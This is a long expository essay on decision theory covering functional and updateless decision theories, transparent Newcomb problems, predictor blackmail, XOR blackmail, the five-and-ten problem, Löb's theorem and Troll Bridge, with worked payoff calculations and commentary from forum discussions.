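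The other player may also be a different agent altogether. Let s be the probability that she runs the same decision procedure with the same result, and suppose that otherwise she cooperates with probability q whatever your procedure outputs. FDT then gives

- cooperate: $1,000,000 × [s + (1 − s)q]
- defect: $1,000,000 × (1 − s)q + $1,000

With these payoffs, cooperating is better when s, the chance that the other player is a copy, is above 0.001. The agent doesn't need a precise value for s, but it does need to know what counts as running the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for calculators of different designs and for occasional errors, but give no general test for whether two procedures are the same. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that without such a test, an FDT agent would reliably cooperate only with copies that share its source code.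 The commenter adds that a good test might have to depend on the decision, because two agents could be similar enough for one choice but not for another.

Nick Beckstead raised the same difficulty in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. He asked how, if you control everyone who sufficiently resembles you, you would estimate the number of votes your favoured presidential candidate gains when you vote. The standard answer is one. Demski said he would ask how strongly your decision correlates with other people's, and how that correlation changes if you forget some of the relevant information. Forgetting usually increases it a lot. He still thinks the answer rarely matters in practice, because if such considerations would change your vote, you belong to a very small group of voters who reason this way, and you should mostly act as if you controlled only your own vote.

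A commenter on the exchange proposed a model with ten voters and two candidates but left it unsolved. Either every voter has a 60% chance of voting for your candidate, or every voter has a 40% chance, and you consider these equally likely. If you vote for your candidate, the probability of the favourable electorate rises to 0.6, and the expected number of votes for your candidate from the other nine people is

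9 × (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 4.68.

If you vote for the opponent, the expected number of other voters who support your candidate is 4.32, which is 0.36 lower than if you vote for your candidate. With a million other voters, the difference would be 40,000. A poll that revealed which kind of electorate you were in would reduce the difference to zero, unless you followed Demski's suggestion and ignored the poll.

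FDT may not count these extra votes. The voters share a tendency, but nothing in the model implies that they share a decision procedure, so the correlation may be no more relevant than the colour of the calculators. The commenter doubts that any objective fact links one person's decision to another's, and thinks the link depends on how you model other people. An evidential theorist can accept this, because what counts as evidence always depends on what the agent already knows. Someone who believes that the other voters are instances of herself would find it harder to accept, since two people with different models of the same electorate would disagree about how many of her there are.

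## Transparent boxes and blackmail by a predictor

In Newcomb's problem and the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent chooses before it can see what the predictor or the twin has done. Gibbard and Harper described a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full. Its predictions are right 99% of the time. The agent sees the million in the second box before choosing.

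EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, as they did for an agent that had looked into the opaque box. You can see that you are choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. But agents who reason like this rarely see the million. The predictor usually foresees that they would take both boxes and leaves the second one empty, so their expected payoff is

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

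An agent could follow any of four decision rules:

| Rule | Probability of a full box | Payoff if full | Payoff if empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box if full, both if empty | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Always one box | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Always both boxes | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Both if full, one box if empty | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $10,010 |

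Before the prediction, an evidential or causal agent would pay up to $979,010 to bind itself to the best of these rules. Once it sees the million, it would rather be free to take both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues note that the question "Why ain'cha rich?", which evidential theorists use against CDT in the original problem, applies here to EDT as well.

### A prediction about a rule

Some versions of the problem say only that the predictor fills the second box if it expects you to take just that box. A contrary agent takes both boxes if the second is full and only the second if it is empty. The predictor's forecast of this agent's act is wrong whether or not it fills the box, so no predictor can be 99% accurate about this agent.

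The philosopher Christopher Meacham avoided the difficulty by excluding such agents. MacDermott and colleagues instead have the predictor forecast only how the agent would respond to seeing a full box. The contrary agent would take both boxes if it saw a full one, so an accurate predictor leaves the box empty. The agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. The forecast is correct, even though the agent never sees a full box.

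They draw a general principle from this: a prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule and not on its act. If the prediction depends on the act, and the agent sees the result before acting, the graph contains a loop. If it depends on the rule, there is no loop:

```
decision rule ───→ prediction ───→ contents of second box
      │                                 │         │
      ↓                                 │         │
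   choice ←───── what the agent sees ───┘         │
      │                                           │
      └────────────→ payoff ←─────────────────────┘
```

Leaving causation out of the description would not have solved the problem. The contrary agent also falsifies the purely statistical claim that the box is full in 99% of cases where the agent takes one box and empty in 99% of cases where it takes both.

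### Choosing a rule before looking

Let D be the agent's choice, D̃ its decision rule, O what it observes and U its payoff. CDT chooses the act d that maximises

E[U | do(D = d), O = o].

An *updateless* version of CDT chooses the rule d̃ that maximises

E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)],

and then does whatever that rule says for the observation it has made. The agent still uses its eyes, since the rule may prescribe different acts for full and empty boxes. But it doesn't use what it sees to decide which rule is best.

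This changes CDT in two ways, and MacDermott and colleagues argue that both are necessary. An agent that evaluated rules but still conditioned on seeing a full box would value the one-boxing rule at $1,000,000 and the two-boxing rule at $1,001,000. If it instead ignored the observation but intervened on its act, it would face the ordinary Newcomb problem, where CDT takes both boxes.

In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, DiGiovanni mentions hearing people cite the algorithmic ontology as a motivation for updateless decision theory in general. An agent doesn't need that ontology to take one box in the transparent-box problem, because here too the agent's rule is a physical cause of the prediction. Updateless CDT therefore takes one box, although it still defects against a twin. An agent that identifies with its algorithm but conditions on what it sees cooperates with its twin and takes both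 transparent boxes.

FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it combines the two ideas. Their agent uses an observation to pick out which output of her decision procedure she is choosing, in this case the output for a full box. She does not condition on the observation. If she imagines that output being "take both", she imagines that the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the box empty, even though she can see a million dollars in it.

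### Threats against agents who would pay

The same reasoning has a more practical use in resisting blackmail. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a wealthy artificial agent that trades on the stock market. A researcher who has the agent's source code and can predict it perfectly has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus can be stopped from activating only if the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay.

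If the virus is already out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so both CDT and EDT recommend paying. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent whose rule is to refuse never faces the threat and loses nothing.

Refusing can be the better rule even when the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the researcher forecasts the agent's response correctly with probability R, and the virus costs exactly $150 million if it activates. The expected cost is then 100R million dollars for a rule of paying and 150(1 − R) million dollars for a rule of refusing, so refusing is better when R is above 0.6. At 99% accuracy, the rule of paying costs $99 million on average and the rule of refusing costs $1.5 million.

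Updateless CDT refuses, for the same reason that it takes one box. But Soares and Fallenstein show that this depends on when the researcher obtained the information. In their "retro blackmail" case, the researcher copies the agent's original source code, and the agent can then modify itself to refuse. The researcher works out from the old code whether it will do so. Nothing the agent does now can affect the copied code or the calculation based on it, so on a causal view its decision to modify itself comes too late to deter the threat. The agent may even do better by leaving itself unmodified, because if it is certain that the researcher will predict payment, the modification would only commit it to losing $150 million instead of $100 million.

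Soares and Fallenstein conclude that updateless CDT still pays here. An agent that also identified with its algorithm would treat the researcher's calculation as another instance of its own reasoning, and would modify itself to refuse. So an agent can reach the right policy towards ordinary blackmail without the algorithmic ontology, but seems to need it when the predictor relies on information from before the agent could choose a policy.

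### What a victim would have to believe

Nearly everyone agrees that it is good to become someone who refuses to give in to blackmail, if you can do so before the blackmailer makes a prediction. The harder question is why someone who already faces the threat, and has never thought about the matter, should refuse. Elias Schmied pressed this question in *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (July 2026). His blackmailer, a near-perfect predictor, will publish an embarrassing secret unless you pay $100. The blackmailer loses a little by making the threat, and would not have made it without predicting that you would pay.

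FDT's supporters often point out that agents who refuse do better. Schmied replies that this is a reason to become such an agent in advance, which does not help a victim who had no chance to prepare. His starkest example is an AI that someone blackmails the moment it is created. He thinks that refusing makes sense for such a victim only on one of three metaphysical claims:

- **Other branches of reality exist.** You are in a branch where you face the threat, but your refusal affects other branches, where the blackmailer leaves you alone.
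- **Refusing makes the present reality impossible.** There is only one reality, and if you refuse, the threat never happened and something else did.
- **You may be an abstract computation.** What is deciding is the mathematical object that determines whether the threat occurs in the physical world, and you might be inside it.

He sets aside predictors that simulate their victims in detail. A victim of such a predictor could refuse simply because they might be the simulation, as in Neal's argument for taking one box. He also considers a victim who cares about alternative realities without believing in them, but doubts that anyone would care about something they thought unreal.

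The claim about other branches fits Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, whose metaphysics he stated openly. In a comment on the essay, he recalls that the theory's default setting was the "Level 4 Multiverse", the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every mathematical structure exists. Updating on an observation means giving zero weight to the possible worlds that conflict with it, and Dai asks why an agent should stop caring about those worlds if they are all real. He agrees that the presentation of FDT played down this side of the theory. This justification is harder to extend to logically impossible worlds, since it seems to make no sense to say that they exist too.

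DiGiovanni sees the appeal of the mathematical universe hypothesis, which promises to explain why our universe has its particular laws, but he is unconvinced by it. Another commenter objects to how Schmied describes the branches, arguing that you are already safe in those where the blackmailer made no threat, so refusing cannot make you safer there. But it can give those branches more weight relative to the ones with threats. Schmied agrees that his wording was loose.

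Nate Soares's view is closer to the claim about impossibility. He discusses Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds you dying in the desert and takes you to the city only after predicting that you will pay $10,000 on arrival. Soares argues that keeping the money once you are at the cash machine is not a guaranteed gain, although it looks like one. If the driver predicted accurately, nobody can be in the city and fail to pay, so when you imagine not paying, you should imagine dying in the desert.

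His argument proceeds by cases. Everyone agrees that you should keep the money if the driver's reasoning went wrong, so the dispute can only be about the case where the driver reasoned correctly. Applied to the transparent boxes, this gives the same figures as before. A predictor that reads your rule correctly with probability 0.98, and otherwise tosses a coin, is right 99% of the time. If it reads your rule, one-boxing on a full box is worth $999,000 more than two-boxing. If it tosses a coin and the coin fills the box, which has probability 0.01, one-boxing loses $1,000. The overall advantage of one-boxing is

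0.98 × $999,000 − 0.01 × $1,000 = $979,010.

When Soares put the argument to Joe Carlsmith, Carlsmith suggested that someone already in the city could accept the division into cases and still refuse to pay, since refusing would show that the driver had made a mistake. Soares answers that the passenger does not control the driver's accuracy. A causal theorist can reply that the passenger does not control his location either. Soares holds the reliability of the prediction fixed and lets the observed situation vary, while the causal theorist does the opposite. The causal theorist's choice seems more natural for someone who can see that he is in the city. Schmied quotes Soares as agreeing that "you're flat-out metaphysically wrong" would be a valid objection to his position, but that the charge of giving up a guaranteed payoff would not.

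Some defenders of FDT say that the impossible situations exist only in the calculation. Every decision theory has to consider acts the agent will not perform, and under determinism those acts were never possible. Schmied sees an important difference between a causal agent, which imagines situations it could make actual by choosing them, and an FDT agent, which considers whether its choice might rule out the very situation it is in. He regards the FDT agent's reasoning as a metaphysical stance, even if the agent calls it a convenient fiction.

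A commenter replies that Schmied confuses what an agent believes with what it uses to decide. The agent can be certain that it is facing a threat and still ignore this when comparing rules. Just as a CDT agent eliminates possible futures when it picks an act, an FDT agent eliminates possible situations when it picks a rule, and neither has to treat the alternatives as real. A second commenter adds, more concretely, that an agent imagining a different situation may just be using a shorthand for modelling the reasoning of the blackmailer, who certainly exists.

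These replies show that Schmied's list is incomplete, since a victim could refuse because of a view about rationality rather than about what exists. But such a victim can't answer Schmied's question of whom refusing is better for, because in the only situation the victim believes to be real, refusing means the secret gets out.

One commenter tried to make this seem less strange by comparing it with poker, where good strategy may tell you to roll dice and fold on certain rolls. Nobody thinks that following the dice requires unusual metaphysics. Schmied answers that poker is usually a repeated game, in which your habits affect later hands. A simpler difference is that refusing the blackmailer leaves the victim worse off than paying would, while following the dice doesn't reduce a poker player's expected winnings. In equilibrium, a player randomises only between moves with the same expected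 value against the opponent's strategy.

### Commitment theory

Schmied had offered a way to avoid the metaphysics in an earlier essay, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*. He suggests that members of LessWrong, the online forum where much of the discussion of FDT and updateless decision theory takes place, have been answering a different question from academic decision theorists, who study which choices are rational. The forum's members have been working on what he calls commitment theory, the study of how you should bind your future self to choices that will be irrational when the time comes.

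Since it is useful to commit yourself before a blackmailer or a driver in the desert makes a prediction, you could make a general commitment now to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to. Schmied calls this "the great commitment" and thinks it is beneficial by definition. You can work out its exact content later. He claims that it has the same practical implications as FDT, but someone who follows it can admit that paying the driver is irrational and still pay out of loyalty to an earlier self.

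To test this, he adapts a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two transparent boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death. The right box will cover your home in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because it expected you to take the right box on seeing a bomb. If it had expected you to take the left box, it would have put no bomb there. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases.

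FDT recommends taking the left box and burning to death. If you follow a rule of taking the left box, you will almost certainly find it empty and avoid the cleaning, and you will die with probability 10⁻²⁴. If you follow a rule of taking the right box, you will almost certainly have to clean for hours. The left-box rule is therefore better unless you consider death about 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. Wolfgang Schwarz calls this recommendation "insane". Schmied tries to make it understandable as the act of someone who made a commitment, had terrible luck and keeps his word. He says it is an empirical question whether anybody could do this, but he thinks some commitment of this kind is possible, since people sometimes get up early only because they told themselves to the night before.

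In a comment, Dai objects to giving up the word "rational". He does not want to concede that we should make our future selves irrational while there may still be a more elegant theory on which we always do what is rational. Schmied suggests that rationality might have two sides, one for choosing and one for committing. Dai would accept a compromise for the sake of persuasion only if it were easy to correct later, because otherwise it would leave people more confused about rationality.

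Commitment theory also does not help every agent. A commitment that you make for its causal benefits can only influence later predictions, so retro blackmail would still work. Schmied replies that this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting our earlier selves closely enough to tell whether we would make the great commitment or adopt FDT. This reply is plausible for people but less convincing for a program whose original code someone has kept, and it does not help the newly created AI that receives a threat before it can commit to anything.

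Schmied agrees that commitment theory is ultimately inadequate, because he thinks nobody can avoid the metaphysics. According to *Decision theory and metaphysics*, his introduction to the series, a third essay argues that the metaphysics FDT needs is true. He starts from the possibility that you are a "freak observer", a chance process that produces your present experience, so that the world you seem to perceive isn't the one you are in. He thinks you can never reduce the probability of this to zero, so you should give some weight to every universe that, as far as you can tell, might contain such an observer.

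In some of these universes, the predictor considered blackmailing someone just like you and decided against it. The predictor made no threat because that person was disposed to refuse, and your decision to refuse matches that disposition. So even as a freak observer, you have a reason to refuse if you care what happens to that person. You would gain nothing yourself, because your own experience would vanish immediately.

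This gives the victim some reason to refuse, but not necessarily enough. If universes without the threat have very little weight, the harm from refusing in universes with the threat outweighs the benefit in those without it, and the victim should pay. Schmied's argument for refusing therefore requires that the initial weight of universes without the threat not be much lower than that of universes with it. He finds this plausible but leaves open how to assign the weights, so his argument explains why a victim might refuse but doesn't show that refusing is right.

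### XOR blackmail

In the cases above, EDT and CDT give the same advice once the agent has seen the box or received the threat. Soares and Fallenstein also describe a case that separates them, which others call XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exactly one of these is true". Their trading agent has heard rumours about the head of a company it has invested in. It gives a probability of 0.4% to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts perfectly whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message if exactly one of these is true:

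- there is a scandal
- the agent would pay

The message explains all this and asks for the money.

If an agent receives the blackmail letter and pays, there is no scandal, and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal, and it loses $150 million. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying adds $100 million to the agent's losses without affecting whether there is a scandal.

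Comparing the rules before any message arrives shows how expensive EDT's advice is. The probability of a scandal is 0.4% whichever rule the agent follows. In millions of dollars, the expected losses are

- rule of paying: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2
- rule of refusing: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

An agent that would pay gets the message whenever there is no scandal, so it almost always loses $100 million. An agent that would refuse gets the message only when there is a scandal, so the message is bad news for it but not a reason to pay.

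The tickle defence does not help EDT here, because the agent's disposition and the scandal have no common cause for the agent to notice. The two are unconnected until the researcher decides whether to send the message. The message creates the correlation, and an agent that conditions on the message cannot remove the correlation by examining itself.

Updateless EDT avoids the mistake because, before the message arrives, a policy of paying is not evidence about the scandal. Schmied therefore considers XOR blackmail a better argument against updating than against evidential reasoning. But CDT updates on the message and still refuses, so an agent loses only if it both updates and treats paying as evidence. In the virus case, where paying prevents the damage, CDT pays, and only a commitment or an updateless theory protects the agent.

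## An agent that can prove what it will do

In the five-and-ten problem, a $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table, and an agent that wants only money may take one of them. Nobody has predicted its choice or copied the agent. But the agent knows its own source code, so it may be able to work out which bill it will take before it takes one. It should obviously take the $10, but some precise versions of evidential reasoning lead it to take the $5.

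In a dualistic model, the agent would look up the payoff of each act and take the $10. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents inside their environments, points out that these agents have no function from acts to outcomes to consult. The environment already contains the agent's code, which determines the act. Only one act and one payoff occur, and the agent has to work out what the other act would have led to.

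EDT can't score taking the $10 if the agent is certain that it will take the $5, because it would have to condition on an act with probability zero. Taking the $5 is then the only act with a score, so the agent takes it, and its certainty turns out to be correct.

Everitt and colleagues' requirement that every act have a positive probability gives the other act a score, but that score can still be misleading. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will perform its best act only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. When it conditions on that act, it concludes that its hardware is damaged, and it would pay for a reset. If a reset cost $8, taking the $10 would score 2 and taking the $5 would score 5. The damage really is correlated with the act, but only because damage would cause the act.

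### A proof that makes itself true

An agent could use proofs instead of probabilities. Let A be the bill that the agent's code selects and U the payoff. The agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, of statements of the form

if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y.

If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks sensible, but consider the statement S:

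if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0.

In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The second half of S is therefore true of any agent that takes the $5. If the agent found a proof of S, it would take the $5, which would make both halves of S true. Löb's theorem then implies that a proof of S exists.

In 1955, the logician Martin Löb published the theorem that a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove P if it can prove "if P is provable, then P". The proof uses Kurt Gödel's technique for self-reference to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".

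1. Assume that the system can prove "if P is provable, then P".
2. Suppose that L is provable. Since L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P", the system can prove that too.
3. The system can check the proof of L, so it can also prove that L is provable.
4. From these two results it can prove P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
5. By the assumption in step 1, if L is provable, then P.
6. That conclusion is equivalent to L. The system can carry out all of this reasoning itself, so it has proved L.
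7. It can therefore prove that L is provable, and step 5 then gives P.

*Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) restates the result for any policy that decides which claims to accept. If the policy can conclude that a claim would be correct if accepted, it will end up accepting the claim.

The argument that a proof of S would make S true can be carried out in arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem arithmetic proves S. An agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5, and everything it has proved is true. Jessica Taylor, in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, describes such *spurious counterfactuals* as self-fulfilling certainty. The agent becomes sure of what it will do, infers that any other act would end terribly, and so does what it was sure it would do.

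Real programs can search only for proofs up to some length k. A bounded form of Löb's theorem covers many of these cases, and it can also help agents. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") plays the Prisoner's Dilemma by looking for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate when k is large enough, even though it seems circular for a program to cooperate only after proving that it will. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) put the theory of such programs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Where an outcome depends on an open question about proof length, they state that dependence in their theorem.

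*Math for AI safety* (2026) lists an open problem about bounded Löb arguments: if the premise has a proof of k symbols, how long might the shortest proof of the conclusion be? Without a good bound on that length, we can't say in general how long an agent would have to search before finding a proof that leads it to take the $5.

### Supposing what physics rules out

CDT handles the five-and-ten problem easily. It sets the act by intervention, regardless of how the act could come about, so taking the $10 scores 10 and taking the $5 scores 5, even for an agent that is certain it will take the $5. But to evaluate taking the $10, that agent has to suppose that its hardware runs code that selects the $5 while its hand takes the $10, which is physically impossible.

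Taylor objects with a demon that searches the universe for violations of physics and destroys everything if it finds one. Physics is never violated, so the demon never acts and should make no difference to anyone's choice. But it does affect CDT's calculation. Let p be the agent's probability that its physical state determines it to take the $5, and suppose that the end of the universe is worth −1,000:

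| | State determines $5 | State determines $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Take $5 | 5 | −1,000 |
| Take $10 | −1,000 | 10 |

CDT scores taking the $5 at 1,005p − 1,000 and taking the $10 at 10 − 1,010p, so the $5 is better when p is above about 0.501. An agent that leans slightly towards expecting to take the $5 will therefore take it, so its expectation is self-fulfilling here too, even without a proof.

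The objection works against causal theorists who suppose miracles, or who intervene on the act in a model that includes the demon. On Dorr's reading of counterfactuals, a different act would have followed from a slightly different past, so the demon would have found no violation. Sandgren and Williamson's selective theory ignores the two cells in which the agent would break a law. Both approaches give scores of 5 and 10. A causal theorist could also leave the demon out of the model because it never does anything, but would then need to explain why an agent may ignore a mechanism it knows is real.

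### Searching from the best outcome down

Soares and Fallenstein describe a proof-searching agent that avoids the trap. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a policy that provably leads to each one, and adopts the first policy it finds. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with a payoff of $10. If it found a proof that taking the $5 yields $10, it would take the $5 and receive $5, so the proof's conclusion would be false. No such proof exists, assuming that everything provable in arithmetic is true. The agent can prove directly from the description of the environment that taking the $10 yields $10, so it takes the $10 before considering any worse payoff.

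This agent doesn't need to find its copies in the environment, because any proof about the outcome already accounts for them. In the retro blackmail case, the researcher's calculation from the agent's original code is part of the environment. The agent can prove that refusing leads to no threat, so, unlike updateless CDT, it refuses.

Soares and Fallenstein still consider the method unsatisfactory. It requires an idealised device that can tell whether a proof exists, and it gives no guidance when the outcome depends on chance. It can also lose to a less capable opponent. In a game they take from Vladimir Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the total is at most 10, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down, and otherwise both get nothing. A human who has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor writes 9, and the agent foresees this and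 writes 1.

The method can also fail when an agent uses it to evaluate another program. Suppose the outputs High, Med and Low pay $3, $2 and $1, and a program always outputs Low. We can prove that the program never outputs Med, so "if it outputs Med, the payoff is $3" is vacuously true. The method may then pick Med as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether it makes sense to wonder what would happen if such a program "chose" High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

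### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem that defeats this kind of agent as well. The agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay on its side, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, and the explosion is worth −10. In the purely logical version, the troll does this if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, that is, if it can prove a contradiction. The agent chooses the act with the highest payoff that it can prove, and it can reason as follows:

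1. Suppose arithmetic proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose I cross anyway.
2. I cross only if I have also proved that crossing yields 0 or 10.
3. These proofs contradict each other, given that I cross, so arithmetic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing yields −10.

So if arithmetic proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves that crossing yields −10, so the agent does not cross.

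Staying is understandable for an agent that acts only on proofs. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove the bridge is safe. Demski objects that the agent is *certain* the bridge would have exploded. It reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

In the probabilistic version, the agent also makes the wrong choice. It follows EDT with a "chicken rule", which makes it perform any act it gives probability zero. An agent with this rule can't be certain of its own choice while its beliefs are consistent, so it avoids spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10 but crosses anyway. Crossing had the lower score, so the chicken rule must have caused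 it to cross, and the bridge explodes. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing yields −10.

The agent here values crossing at −10, whereas one that gave the explosion a probability of 1% should value it at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. This agent would refuse to cross even if it would lose only a millionth of a unit in the explosion, because it treats the explosion as inevitable if it crosses. As in the cosmic ray case, the agent judges an act by the abnormal circumstances in which it would perform that act.

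Experience doesn't help if the troll also punishes crossings the agent makes at random to explore. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. Demski says an agent using it might cross safely for years and then stop when it finds the proof. A simple learning program that doesn't reason about proofs could keep crossing if it started out optimistic enough.

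One commenter finds the agent's reasoning sane. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that it is consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so it had better not cross. Demski replies with an analogy to chess. A player considering a move should work out its consequences without assuming that only a lunatic would make it. Otherwise the player may avoid a good move because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because the player avoids it. Demski's reply seems right, since the agent's only evidence against crossing is its own refusal to cross.

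Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". Inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, because it would both lead the agent to cross and cause the explosion. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, he says that EDT and CDT give the same advice about the original lesion, and that Troll Bridge is needed to make the two types of theory really differ. The tickle defence is unavailable here because the agent can't verify its own consistency by introspection. EDT fails because an agent using it adds the act to what it knows and works out what follows, as the proof-searching agent does. An agent whose theory has a separate account of counterfactuals can accept that crossing would be evidence of inconsistency and still deny that the bridge would explode.

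The problem may not separate the theories completely. A commenter on *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* suggests treating conditional probability as a basic quantity instead of defining it as a ratio. The agent could then have sensible expectations about acts it assigns probability zero, and the commenter claims that a theory like EDT could solve both problems this way. If so, Troll Bridge is an objection to the usual definition of conditional probability rather than to evidential reasoning in general.

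Probabilities do help with a related problem. An agent that must prove its acts are good may be unable to trust a successor that reasons the same way, because it would have to accept that whatever the successor proves is true. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that probabilistic reasoners do not face this obstacle. It also sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time.

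### What a logical counterfactual would have to settle

Both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge seem to require logical counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call them *counterpossibles*, because it is impossible for a fixed computation to give a different output. A theory of them would have to specify which other mathematical facts change along with the output, and give the agent probabilities for the results and a way to learn them.

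Ordinary logic can't be used to work out what would be true if something impossible were true, because everything follows from a contradiction. If 1 + 1 were 3, then 2 would be 3. But 1 is also 1 + 1 − 1, which would be 3 − 1, or 2, so 1 + 1 would be 2 + 2, or 4. The answer depends on which inferences one makes first. Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* illustrates a similar problem with the standard theory of counterfactuals. Whales could not have been fish, so the theory counts it as true both that their behaviour would be different if they were fish and that it would be exactly the same.

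Soares and Fallenstein's other proposal is a graph with a node for the agent's algorithm, like the second graph of the twin case. To draw it, someone would have to find every instance of the algorithm in a detailed physical model of the world, including any written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. An opponent that copies the agent's act 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite would need its own link to the node, and so would anyone who relies on a rough model of the agent. There is no general rule for how strong those links should be.

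FDT also has what MacDermott and colleagues call an epistemic problem, because no one can say, even in principle, how experiments could supply its graph. An experimenter can make one machine behave differently, but can't make the same code compile differently everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, since it needs only correlations. But with updateless EDT, an agent that can prove which policy it will follow faces the problem of probability zero again.

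Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that FDT needs counterpossibles less often than its critics think. "My decision algorithm" can refer to whichever algorithm I happen to use. I could have used another one, so I can suppose that my algorithm recommends something different without supposing anything impossible. FDT needs counterpossibles only for an agent that is certain which function it runs and would still run it under the supposition. Few people are in that position, but a program that has read its own source code may be.

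For such agents, Kocurek proposes treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the words mean. The agent considers interpretations on which "my algorithm outputs $10" is true and asks what else is true on them. Kocurek shows how to do this without violating the laws of probability, a problem Schwarz had thought might arise. But there are a vast number of interpretations, and Kocurek admits that which ones are reasonable depends on context. The agent therefore still needs a way to decide what else changes along with the output.

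### Uncertainty about mathematics

An agent might avoid impossible suppositions by treating its own output as a mathematical fact that it doesn't yet know, like a distant digit of pi. It could then condition on each possible output. Soares and Fallenstein warn that this could bring back EDT's difficulties. Once the agent works out its output, the alternatives have probability zero. Before that, its beliefs about what follows from a very unlikely output may be poor.

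The agent could instead set aside what it has worked out, as an updateless agent sets aside what it has seen. Suppose a predictor asks you for $100 if a certain digit of pi is odd. If the digit is even, it gives you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid. Before you calculate the digit, a rule of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

If you then find that the digit is odd, the case in which you receive the $10,000 is impossible. To follow the rule, you must reason from beliefs that include enough mathematics to understand the predictor but not enough to calculate the digit. The commenter on Taylor's essay doubts that such beliefs would be any good, because learning how source code relates to behaviour requires the reasoning that the agent is supposed to set aside.

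Wei Dai's doubt that impossible worlds are real applies here, because the case in which you receive the $10,000 is now an impossible world. In his comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, he notes that the early versions of his own theory update on mathematical facts. He says that a later version tried to change this, but that he doesn't find its approach very satisfying, and that progress on decision theory has largely stalled.

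Elias Schmied replies that learning a mathematical fact is also an experience, and any experience could be mistaken. You might be in a world where the digit is even and you have miscalculated, so you can care about that world without believing in impossible ones. Another commenter objects that this makes the agent imagine itself malfunctioning, which is what went wrong in the cosmic ray case. Schmied's suggestion may explain why someone would care about the world where the digit is even, but it doesn't give a reliable way to calculate what would happen there.

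### Starting from the agent

Taylor thinks that no theory of logical counterfactuals can fully succeed, because reasoning about an incoherent world eventually reaches a contradiction. Her essay considers two alternatives. One, *counterfactual nonrealism*, holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if you had acted differently. While you are uncertain what you will do, you can still ask what follows from each act, which is enough to make a decision. But this view allows spurious counterfactuals, and she accepts that it probably needs something like the chicken rule, which brings back the Troll Bridge problem.

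She came to prefer a view on which your source code depends on your policy. Suppose a robot reads that its code is A, which takes the $5. If it had taken the $10 instead, it would have had different code, perhaps B, and would have read B. This supposition changes the past, since the programmers would have written different code, but it isn't contradictory. So the robot can consider taking the $10 even if it has a proof that code A takes the $5.

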